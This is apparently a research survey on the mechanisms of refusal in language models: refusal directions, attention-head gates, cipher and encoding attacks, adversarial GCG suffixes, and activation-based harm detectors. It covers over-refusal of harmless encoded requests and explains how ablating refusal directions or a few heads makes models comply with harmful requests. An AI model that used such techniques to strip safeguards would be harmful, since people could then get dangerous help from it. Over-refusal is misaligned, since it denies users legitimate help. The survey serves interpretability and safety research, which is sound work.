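The number of refusal directions depends on which prompts researchers compare and on whether they ask how a model represents refusal or how to control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime, and of requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

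Adding nearly any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused, though the style of the refusals differed. The similarity is less striking because, at the strengths reported in the main results, the models refused almost everything, harmful or harmless, so their scores would be about the same whichever direction was added. However, Joad and colleagues also report a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

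Their removal test is more informative. They took harmful prompts that each model refused and measured how many it stopped refusing without a given direction:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of the 11 single-category directions | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

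The mixed direction is still a single vector, so its success suggests that one direction can control most refusals if it is computed from varied enough prompts, and that a narrow set of prompts gives a poor estimate. But Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety prompts while leaving refusal rates of 30% to 50% on other kinds of prompts. That result is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table.

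To explain the pattern, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation with a small number of features. A core set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. Different mixtures of the same features would produce directions that differ but overlap.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. Each set contains a request that the model should refuse because it lacks the knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. The closer matching of prompts probably explains part of why these values are higher than Joad and colleagues'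 values. The choice of layer may also contribute, because Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions are most similar.

The shared part transferred unevenly. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, compared with 58% to 63% in the reverse direction. Signals specific to one kind of refusal became prominent in later layers. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

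Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They looked for the number beyond which more directions added little, both for causing refusals and for suppressing them. When they computed directions from harmful and harmless prompts, one was enough in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Different ways of calculating it produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. They then studied refusals unrelated to safety, such as when a model instructed to decline every request is asked about nuclear fission. Even five directions, computed from refusing and compliant replies to the same harmless queries, did not reliably control these refusals.

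For safety refusals, these studies are compatible with Arditi and colleagues' findings. One well-chosen direction is usually enough to control the behaviour in models of this size, even though the activations contain more structure than that direction captures. This finding provides little evidence about refusals for other reasons.

### How many components do the work

Many components can jointly produce a single refusal direction. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks. They looked for the smallest set of blocks that reproduced the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream at a chosen layer. Depending on the model, 28% to 48% of the blocks before that layer were enough. Removing the direction from only those blocks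 was 88% to 101% as successful at drawing harmful replies as removing it from the residual stream. About half of the residual stream's dimensions accounted for most of the effect.

Siu and colleagues call this sparse, although a third of the blocks is far more than one gate and a few amplifiers. Much of the difference comes from the unit of analysis. A block contains all of a layer's attention heads or an entire MLP, so the whole block is counted even if only one head matters.

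Two of the models also appear in Frank's study. In Phi-4-mini, the set contains nine MLPs and only two attention blocks, one of them in layer 13, where Frank found the gate. In Gemma-2-2B, the studies could not have agreed on the gate's location, because Frank's candidate is in layer 13 and Siu and colleagues searched only earlier layers. The large share of MLPs in both models suggests that a search limited to attention heads misses much of the mechanism.

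Another method locates refusal in a different part of the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, found that the MLP channels most relevant to refusal were dense in the early and final layers and sparse in the middle. They identified these channels by placing either a refusing or a compliant opening after the same harmful prompt and comparing the model's next word. Because the opening is already there, early layers have to read it and final layers have to continue it, so the method probably gives less weight to the decision made in the layers between. The selected channels hold under 5% of the model's parameters, but this doesn't measure how concentrated refusal is, because the researchers chose in advance how many to select.

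Selecting which weights to train reduced refusals of harmless prompts much more than refusals of harmful ones. Training Llama 3.1 8B to refuse requests about crime by changing all the MLP output weights made it refuse 86.0% of the harmful prompts and 15.4% of the harmless ones. Changing only the selected weights made it refuse 83.6% of the harmful prompts and 2.6% of the harmless ones.

### A multilingual model that writes refusals late

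Translating a harmful request into another language changes every word but keeps the request harmful. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied the effect of translation in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that reasons in text before it replies. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks (experts). Such models often refuse a request in English but comply with it in a language with less training data.

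The model represented harm similarly in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between their harmfulness directions in layer 11 of 19. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to this harm signal in every layer and was largest in the last ones. In those layers, the model used almost entirely different experts for harmful requests in English than in the Indian languages, which Kompella and Mahajan suggest as a reason for the uneven refusals.

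They then added the harm direction to requests the model had answered. Adding it once, at layer 10, made refusal words more likely in the next few layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it again for each new token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests and 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

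In the last layer, the mixture-of-experts block made refusal more likely, while attention had the opposite effect. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. Editing the individual attention heads that the analysis had linked to the effect changed almost nothing.

The late location is partly due to how the direction was measured. Kompella and Mahajan computed their refusal direction from activations at the model's verdict, after its reasoning, whereas Arditi and colleagues and Frank measured activations at the end of the prompt. Activations are also generally unusually large in the last layer. When Kompella and Mahajan varied the layer at which they added the harm direction, the refusal rate was 93% at layer 8 but 29% at layer 14. The decision therefore seems to form in the middle layers,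 as in the other models, and the late layers turn it into words.

The opposing attention block does not seem to be a product of method alone, since a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar arrangement. This model complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. A method that includes indirect effects found an attention block that opposed refusal as strongly as the experts promoted it. Output attribution gave the attention blocks almost no role, just as it missed an important component in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-30B-A3B does not reason before replying, so it can't be used to confirm that refusals build up during generation.

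Models still differ when researchers apply the same method to each. When Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction only from the blocks outside their selected sets, harmful replies remained rare in Gemma-2-2B (1.6%) and Phi-4-mini (3.3%) but reached 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. The latter two seem to hold the refusal signal in more places. Newer models do not consistently depend less on such directions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models. After removal, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one, depending on the pair and method.

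### Refusal in models without attention

A state-space model updates a running summary of the text at each token, rather than using attention heads to carry information between token positions. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether such models also contain a refusal direction. It studied Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model; RWKV-6, which uses another form of running summary; and Zamba2, which combines state-space layers with attention.

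The researchers ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through a transformer and the other model, then calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. They used this rotation to map the transformer's refusal direction to the other model, removed the mapped direction from that model, and counted how many harmful prompts drew an unsafe reply. The table gives the results for directions from Llama 3.1 8B.

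| Model and place of removal | Nothing removed | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the transformer's direction worked about as well as removing the model's own, which led to unsafe replies to 41.5% of the prompts. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker, because removing even a random direction led to unsafe replies to a third of the prompts.

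Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the architectures share one representation of refusal. They argue that a rotation can't create a direction that the second model lacks. But a rotation can turn any direction onto any other, and they calculated theirs from harmful and harmless prompts, so it would tend to line up the two models' harm signals even if those signals were otherwise organised differently. A test on unfamiliar categories of harm supports their conclusion better. On the hardest category, a harm probe carried over from a transformer to Falcon-Mamba scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two probes' scores also rose and fell together across the other categories.

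In Falcon-Mamba, where Bosco and Srinivasan measured the direction mattered more than where they added it. A direction computed from each layer's output, before it is added to the residual stream, reduced successful attacks from 98% to about 6%, whether they added the direction to the layer outputs or to the residual stream. A direction computed from the residual stream itself produced broken text at the same strength, though such directions worked within a narrow range of lower strengths. Arditi and colleagues used residual-stream directions successfully in transformers.

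Falcon-Mamba also shows that a readable signal of harm need not control refusal. Probes could detect harm in the values that set how strongly each token updates the summary, but holding those values constant did not change refusals.

Models without attention heads can therefore have a refusal direction, but not a gate that is an attention head. Even in Zamba2, which has attention heads, removing the direction from the attention layers had much less effect than removing it from the state-space layers. Bosco and Srinivasan identified the layer outputs where the refusal direction can be measured, but they did not identify a component that triggers refusal in the way Frank's gate appears to.

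## Rewriting a request in a cipher

A cipher can change every letter of a request while preserving its meaning for anyone who can decode it. If a model decodes that meaning only in its later layers, it may detect the harm too late to refuse. Frank tested this on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the three models with a candidate gate (an attention head that appears to start a refusal).

### What the cipher did inside the models

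Frank reused each model's 120 pairs of prompts and enciphered the sensitive prompts. The rest of the input contained the information needed to decode them. For Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the sensitive prompts were harmful requests, mostly from HarmBench, a public test set. For Qwen3-8B, they were the questions about Chinese politics, which that model seldom refuses even in plain text.

The experiment measures detection by projecting the residual stream onto a direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls when both are written in plain text.

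| Model | Layer measured | Plain text | Cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

The percentages are hard to interpret because harmless text does not score zero. In Qwen3-8B, the plain controls averaged 110.5. Replacing a sensitive subject with a harmless one therefore lowered the score by about 32 points, while the cipher lowered it by 94. Most of the cipher's drop must come from something other than losing the sensitive subject, probably the unusual form of the text.

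All three measurements also come from layers after the gate, which is in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B and layer 13 of the other two models, so they don't show what information the gate received. Frank's layer-by-layer scores are more relevant because they include the gate's layer, where the enciphered prompts scored about as low as the harmless controls. In a pilot with eight prompts in Qwen3-8B, the enciphered prompts scored 5.1 and the controls 7.3.

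Frank then repeated the activation swaps that had identified the gates, but measured their effect along the sensitivity direction. Replacing the gate's activation with the one from the control prompt had 99% less effect under the cipher than in plain text in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and 70% less in Qwen3-8B. The reverse swap, into the control prompt, had 86% less effect in the first two models and 35% less in Qwen3-8B. Frank averaged the absolute size of the changes because changes in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. The figures therefore show how much the gate's activation mattered, but not whether it pushed the model towards refusal.

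The cipher must disrupt other routes to refusal besides the gate. Phi-4-mini still refused almost every plain request when Frank disabled its gate, but it refused none of the 120 enciphered ones. Frank compared each head's contribution along the sensitivity direction in plain text and in cipher, and found that 47 of Phi-4-mini's 768 heads contributed mainly in plain text. The gate ranked fourth by the size of the change.

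The gate's direct contribution to words of refusal fell by 78% under the cipher, but that of Phi-4-mini's top amplifier, a later head, fell by only 26%. The amplifier probably has other sources of input, because it had contributed slightly more when Frank disabled the gate in plain text.

### A signal that arrives after the gate

In layers 24 to 29 of Phi-4-mini, the score for enciphered requests rose above that of the harmless controls. The gate in layer 13 can't use this signal because each layer receives only the output of earlier layers. Even when a head in layer 13 copies information from earlier tokens, it gets their activations at the input to that layer. A result from layer 24 can reach layer 13 only through a word the model generates, which then passes through all the layers as new input.

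If the model spelled out the decoded request in its reply, the gate could then respond, and the model could refuse partway through. Frank's automatic count showed no refusals by Phi-4-mini under the cipher. Either the model did not decode the requests well enough, or it decoded them and did not refuse, or the count missed refusals that came late in a reply.

Frank leaves open whether the late rise occurs because the model partly recovers the meaning or is a by-product of working on a cipher. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) decodes each of a model's intermediate layers as if it were the last and compares how highly each layer ranks the original word and its substitute. The same measurement on Frank's prompts could help answer the question by showing whether Phi-4-mini recovered the words of the request, and in which layer.

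Translation also changes all the words, but it affects a model's computation differently than a cipher does. In the multilingual model Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that a probe could identify a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy in layer 1 but only 40% in layer 11 (chance was 17%). By the middle layers, the model had removed much of the difference between languages, and its harm signal was similar in all of them. It had learned those languages in training, whereas a model has to work out an unfamiliar cipher from the prompt, which may take more layers than there are before the gate.

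Frank locates the failure where the gate reads the detection signal, and so treats it as a routing failure. But Frank's earlier paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), infers routing from cases where the response changes while detection stays intact. Under the cipher, the detection signal also fell, so the model's failure to recognise the request in time explains the result at least as well.

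### Restoring the gate's activation

Frank next tested whether the rest of the mechanism could still produce a refusal. While the model processed an enciphered request, Frank replaced the activation of the gate, a single attention head, at the last prompt token with the one recorded on the plain-text version. Phi-4-mini then refused 58 of the 120 enciphered requests, compared with none without the replacement and 119 in plain text.

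The later layers can therefore turn a restored signal into a refusal even while the model processes a cipher. The exact number of refusals is less certain, because an automatic rule identified them and nobody checked the results. It is also unclear how much the effect depended on the content of the restored activation. Inserting the gate's activation from a harmless plain-text prompt would show whether any plain-text activation has the same effect.

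In Qwen3-8B, Frank restored the gate alone and then groups of three, six and ten heads, but none of these changes produced a refusal. By the automatic count, there were only nine refusals to restore. If each had the same chance of returning as in Phi-4-mini, the chance that none would return is about 0.3%. But nearly all nine refusals concerned Tiananmen, so they are close to one test repeated.

The count is also doubtful for Qwen3-8B. Two people read its replies to the plain prompts, and one marked 22 as refusals while the other marked 44. Nobody read its replies after the heads were restored. The intervention left the MLPs and all earlier token positions unchanged, so it can't show whether Qwen3-8B's refusals depend on those parts or on other heads, or whether no swap of this kind could restore them.

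### Missing refusals and harmful replies

Most replies to enciphered requests were attempts to decode them. A reply that only tries to decode the request is not a refusal, but it gives the user no harmful help and does not count as a flip. Frank acknowledges that the experiment does not show that the models reconstructed the harmful requests. To show that the cipher defeats safety training, a tester would have to find replies that decode the request correctly and then give substantive help with it.

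The fall in the detection signal needs similar caution, because the direction used to measure it came from plain text, and probes can do badly on unfamiliar text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless data set. Accuracy was at least 98% on other prompts from the same two sets, but between 0% and 31% on harmful prompts from HarmBench, depending on the model and the training data.

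Wang and colleagues traced the failures to phrasing and vocabulary. They replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes still flagged most of these prompts as harmful, classifying only 8% to 37% correctly. Rewording the harmless prompts raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%.

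A cipher hides both phrasing and vocabulary, so a probe that relies on them could miss harm that the model has recognised. This error is possible but not demonstrated, because Wang and colleagues did not test ciphers and Frank's direction may be less fragile than the classifiers they trained. The same error could affect Frank's swap tests under the cipher, which used the same direction, but not the count of refusals.

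Frank also compared enciphered harmful prompts only with plain ones, not with enciphered harmless ones. If enciphered harmless prompts scored even lower, the signal would still separate harmful from harmless text, but at lower scores.

### Harmless requests in the same encoding

Harmless requests in the same encoding are just as necessary for interpreting refusals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless ones matched to them by theme. They presented each request in plain text and in an encoding that the models could usually read, and calculated the harm gap:

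Δ = r(harmful) − r(harmless)

where r is the share of requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses exactly the harmful requests has a gap of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
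| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Under the encoding, Llama 3.1 8B refused almost all harmful requests, but it refused harmless ones just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. Qwen2.5 7B refused slightly fewer harmful requests but still distinguished the two kinds fairly well. Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose by even more. A test with only harmful requests would therefore rate Llama as almost perfectly safe and slightly better than Qwen, and would suggest that the encoding made Mistral much safer.

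Difficulty reading the harmless requests does not alone explain the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked the four models to decode the requests, three decoded harmless and harmful ones about equally well. The fourth, Tülu 3, decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones, a difference too small to explain its results.

Frank's cipher eliminated refusals, whereas this encoding led to refusals of almost all harmful requests. The two studies used different models and encodings, and they also counted refusals differently. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge replies, and it counted a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the encoded text or was irrelevant. Two other language models rechecked a sample of 200 replies. Based on one model's labels, an estimated 49% of the judged refusals were repetition or irrelevance; based on the other's, 63%. Frank's count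 treated attempts at decoding as non-refusals. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how the studies classified replies that neither declined nor helped. Leaving out the replies that repeated the text barely changed the harm gaps for this encoding.

The harm gap should not replace the separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Phi-4-mini refused none of Frank's enciphered harmful requests, so its gap could not have been above zero, regardless of how it treated harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B also had a gap of zero, but that was because it refused nearly every request.

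### The template, the encoding and the training

Encoded requests usually come inside a template, a short text that tells the model about the encoding. Zhang and colleagues put the same template around plain requests to separate the template's effect from that of the changed characters. The table gives the harm gap in percentage points, from a second set of runs.

| Model | Plain request | Template only | Template and encoding |
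|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

When the template was added to plain-text requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the harmless ones. Most of the drop in its harm gap therefore came from the template's mention of an encoding. For Qwen2.5 7B, the template made almost no difference, and the changed characters caused the drop. Someone comparing only plain and encoded prompts would have attributed the drop to the changed characters in both models.

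Refusal rates also depend on the encoding. Under a second encoding, Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests, a gap of 18 points compared with zero under the first. Qwen2.5 7B kept a gap of 77 points. Mistral 7B could not decode the text and refused every request, harmful or harmless, so it would have received a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. Of the seven encodings, only these two passed the checks for readability and repetition on more than one model.

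A test that uses only harmful requests can also miss improvement during training. The developers of Tülu 3 released versions of the model from three successive stages of post-training. Between the first and the last, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance, while refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The harm gap therefore rose from 20 to 46 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 38 points for the increase. The gap in plain text rose by almost the same amount, from 55 to 80 points, so training improved the model's discrimination in both forms but barely narrowed the difference between them.

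An operator could reasonably refuse all encoded text on the grounds that few people have an innocent reason to send it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on such a rule. Its success would depend on recognising the format, so a high refusal rate would not be evidence that the model recognises harm in the text.

The control is simple, but researchers seldom use it. Zhang and colleagues read 11 papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), that measured false refusals of harmless requests in transformed form. Handa and colleagues encoded 50 safe requests containing alarming words in five ciphers. The highest false-positive rate was 40%, for gpt-oss-20b.

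Zhang and colleagues tested small models on 200 requests, and they used the same requests to choose their encodings and thresholds. The models refused more than 90% of the encoded harmful requests, so the results don't show whether encoding makes a model treat harmful and harmless requests alike or just pushes both refusal rates towards the maximum. Neither limitation weakens the case for the control, because one model that refuses everything is enough to show why a test needs it.

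### A probe that recognised the requests

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models still represented harm when the text was encoded. They computed a harm direction from activations on the plain requests and applied it to the encoded ones. This direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which suggested that the models still represented the harm but did not act on it.

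Zhang and colleagues withdrew this result after finding a flaw in the design. They had tested the probe on encoded versions of the same requests they used to compute the direction. When a model can decode a request, the encoded and plain versions produce similar activations, so the probe could succeed by recognising the individual request instead of its harmfulness. When they repeated the analysis with separate requests for fitting and testing, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Request length alone scored 0.65, because the harmful requests tended to be longer.

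This error makes a harm signal look better preserved than it is, so it can't explain the drop Frank measured. The corrected scores were also lower than those for unseen requests in plain text, which suggests the encoding weakens the representation of harm, though Zhang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion from so few requests. More or better safety data may be the remedy if the representation is weakened, but if it is intact and unused, developers would need to get the model to refuse when it recognises harm.

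## Text added around an unchanged request

Someone who wants a model to answer a harmful request can also leave the request unchanged and add text before or after it. The added text may be readable, such as a sentence that presents the request as fiction, or it may be a string of word fragments that means nothing to a person. Automated searches produce such strings by changing the added text one token at a time and keeping the changes that make a refusal less likely. The best-studied method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's weights.

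A meaningless string leaves h at 1 along the whole path, but presenting a request as fiction might not.

The effect of added text also depends on its position. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that text placed after a request can't change the activations at the request's tokens, because an edit affects only the tokens at and after it. Any harm signal the model formed at the request's tokens therefore survives. The added text can still affect the template tokens just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Text placed before a request can change the activations at both the request's tokens and the template tokens.

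### A push away from refusal

Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that bypassed refusals in Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful instructions. The activations at the last token before the reply, which had pointed strongly along the refusal direction without the suffix, then looked much like those for harmless instructions. Random suffixes made little difference.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the pattern on a larger scale. For each of four models they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination they measured the suffix push:

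push = a · r − a′ · r

where a is the activation for the plain request, a′ is the activation with the suffix and r is the refusal direction.

A regression then predicted success from three measures: the push, the plain request's alignment with the refusal direction, and the suffix's effect in all other directions. With the other measures at their averages, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 1B and 37 in Llama 2 7B. The push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna 13B, where the plain request's alignment was stronger. The effect in other directions raised the odds of success in two models and lowered them in two.

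These are correlations, but one experiment supports a causal role for the push away from the refusal direction. When Ball and colleagues made the search favour a larger push, the success rate in Llama 3.2 1B rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. The push doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but didn't act on it.

### Tracing the refusal direction to attention heads

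Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads behind this change in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They computed the refusal direction r at layer 12 of the first model and layer 14 of the second, then traced it backwards. An attention head multiplies what it reads by a matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream. For any input x,

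(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

so Wᵀr shows what a head has to read in order to write along r. Suppose a head turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, x₁) and r is (1, 0). The head's output along r is 2x₂, so Wᵀr is (0, 2), and the head contributes to refusal only through the second coordinate of its input. Yin and colleagues added up these vectors for all the heads in a layer, used the sum as the refusal direction for the layer before, and continued down to layer 0.

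The tracing leaves out the MLPs, although other studies found that they contribute much to refusal. The procedure, as the paper describes it, also omits the direct route by which the residual stream carries a head's output unchanged to later layers. An early head's score therefore counts only the effects that pass through other heads in every layer in between, which makes it less reliable than the scores for heads close to layer 12 or 14.

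Each head's score for a prompt is its output at the end of the prompt, measured along the head's own traced direction. Yin and colleagues collected scores for harmless instructions, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for versions of those requests that an attack had altered and the model answered. To compare two sets of scores, they estimated the distributions p₁ and p₂ and calculated their overlap:

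OVL = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Yin and colleagues counted a head as responding to harm if its scores for harmless and refused prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They then sorted these heads by how the attack affected their scores.

| Type of head | Score under a successful attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
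|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-salient | about the same | 80 | 43 |
| Adversarially compromised | lower | 21 | 20 |
| Safety-aligned | higher | 17 | 19 |
| All heads examined | | 416 | 480 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama 3 8B, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of compromised heads from 7 to 45, so the types are ranges on a continuous scale rather than distinct kinds of component.

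### What keeps the middle layers active

Yin and colleagues also split each head's score into one part from the request and one from the added text. The request affected compromised and safety-aligned heads about equally. The added text lowered the scores of compromised heads by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of safety-aligned heads by about as much.

The paper concludes that the model still represents the harm when it complies. But the extra activity in the safety-aligned heads comes from the added text, not the harmful request, and may be a response to text that looks like an attack or is merely strange. Adding the same text to harmless requests would help settle this, as harmless requests in the same encoding did for ciphers.

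Activity across the middle layers gives some further support. Under successful attacks, its average size was 56% of the plain-request level in Llama 2 7B and 72% in Llama 3 8B. But this average ignores sign, so it counts signals both for and against refusal. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced it by only another 18% and 14%, so most of the remaining activity had other sources.

All these results come from successful attacks. From about 10,000 attempts, Yin and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B (3.8%) and 176 for Llama 3 8B (1.8%). If failed attacks suppress the same heads just as much, the suppression can't explain why these attacks succeeded.

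The attempts also came from several methods, including GCG and one where a second language model revises the prompt, so some pairs may not have kept the request word for word. If one method produced most of the successful attempts, the heads may reflect that method more than attacks in general.

### Eight heads are enough to stop most refusals

To test whether the compromised heads affect refusal, Yin and colleagues went back to plain harmful requests with no added text. They changed each chosen head's output o at the end of the prompt to

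o′ = o − 0.8v

where v is the head's traced direction. The table shows how often the models then complied.

| Heads changed | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| 8 compromised heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All compromised heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| As many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

In Llama 3 70B, changing eight heads had almost no effect, and compliance reached about 97% only when 40 were changed. As a share of the heads examined, though, the numbers are similar, at 1.9% in the 8B model and 2.3% in the 70B model. The larger test used only 50 requests, and Yin and colleagues identified the heads from only 40 successful attacks.

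The intervention on these eight heads is enough to stop refusals, but added text may stop them differently. A suffix changes many activations at once, and the changes elsewhere in the model might stop the refusal even if these heads behaved normally. An experimenter could test this by restoring the heads' normal activations while a successful suffix is in place. If the model still complied, the suffix would also be working through other parts of the model. Yin and colleagues don't claim that suffixes work only through these heads.

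The compliance rates may also overstate how much harmful help the model gave. In one printed example, the user asks how to bypass a screening system, and the model begins a guide to using the system instead.

The intervention subtracts a signal and leaves the heads in place, although the paper calls it an ablation. The difference seems to matter. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) switched off up to 20 heads that attend strongly to the system prompt and lost at most one refusal per model. Added text that redirected attention in the same layers ended many refusals in two of their three models. The two papers chose their heads by different criteria, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One explanation is that other components can make up for a missing head but not for one that sends a misleading signal. That would also fit Frank's finding that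 Phi-4-mini kept refusing when its gate was disabled.

### A detector that reads the model's activations

Yin and colleagues used the surviving activity to build a detector. It measures the output of many components along the refusal direction and expresses each value in standard deviations from that component's average on harmless prompts. It then averages the highest values and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. The detector uses any component that separates harmful from harmless prompts well, not just the compromised and safety-aligned heads.

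The paper calls the method training-free because it doesn't train weights. The method still needs labelled prompts to select the components and tune the threshold.

The table compares the detector with each model's own refusals on ten data sets. It reports macro-F1, which averages the accuracy scores for harmful and harmless prompts and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Own refusals | Detector |
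|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |

The detector beat the models' own refusals in every case, but only its Llama 3 8B version beat either WildGuard (0.880) or Qwen3Guard (0.877). All seven versions beat LlamaGuard 3 (0.599) and LlamaGuard 4 (0.666). These scores are averages weighted by data set size, and one set of attack prompts, SALAD-Bench, supplies 39% of the examples. LlamaGuard 3 scored only 0.455 on that set, which accounts for much of its low average.

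The detector often did very well on prompts designed to get past safeguards. With it, Gemma 2B's score on SALAD-Bench rose from 0.270 to 0.976. But in Llama 2 7B, the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the three sets of attack prompts.

False alarms are a more serious weakness. The detector in Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The model itself wrongly refused even more of them, 67%. With error rates this high, an operator could hardly use either to filter such prompts.

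### How a suffix captures attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested which later tokens a suffix acts on. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B and selected 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly all of the attacks failed when they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when they stopped other tokens from doing so.

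The suffix must do more than make the model open its reply with agreement. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif supplied an agreeable opening themselves and blocked the same connection, and for most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

They also tested sufficiency, using 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. This places the model's failure to refuse at those tokens, but doesn't show that the suffix's content alone causes it, because the copied output includes information from both the request and the suffix.

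To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score for a group of tokens T:

D(T) = (Y(T) · Y) / (Y · Y)

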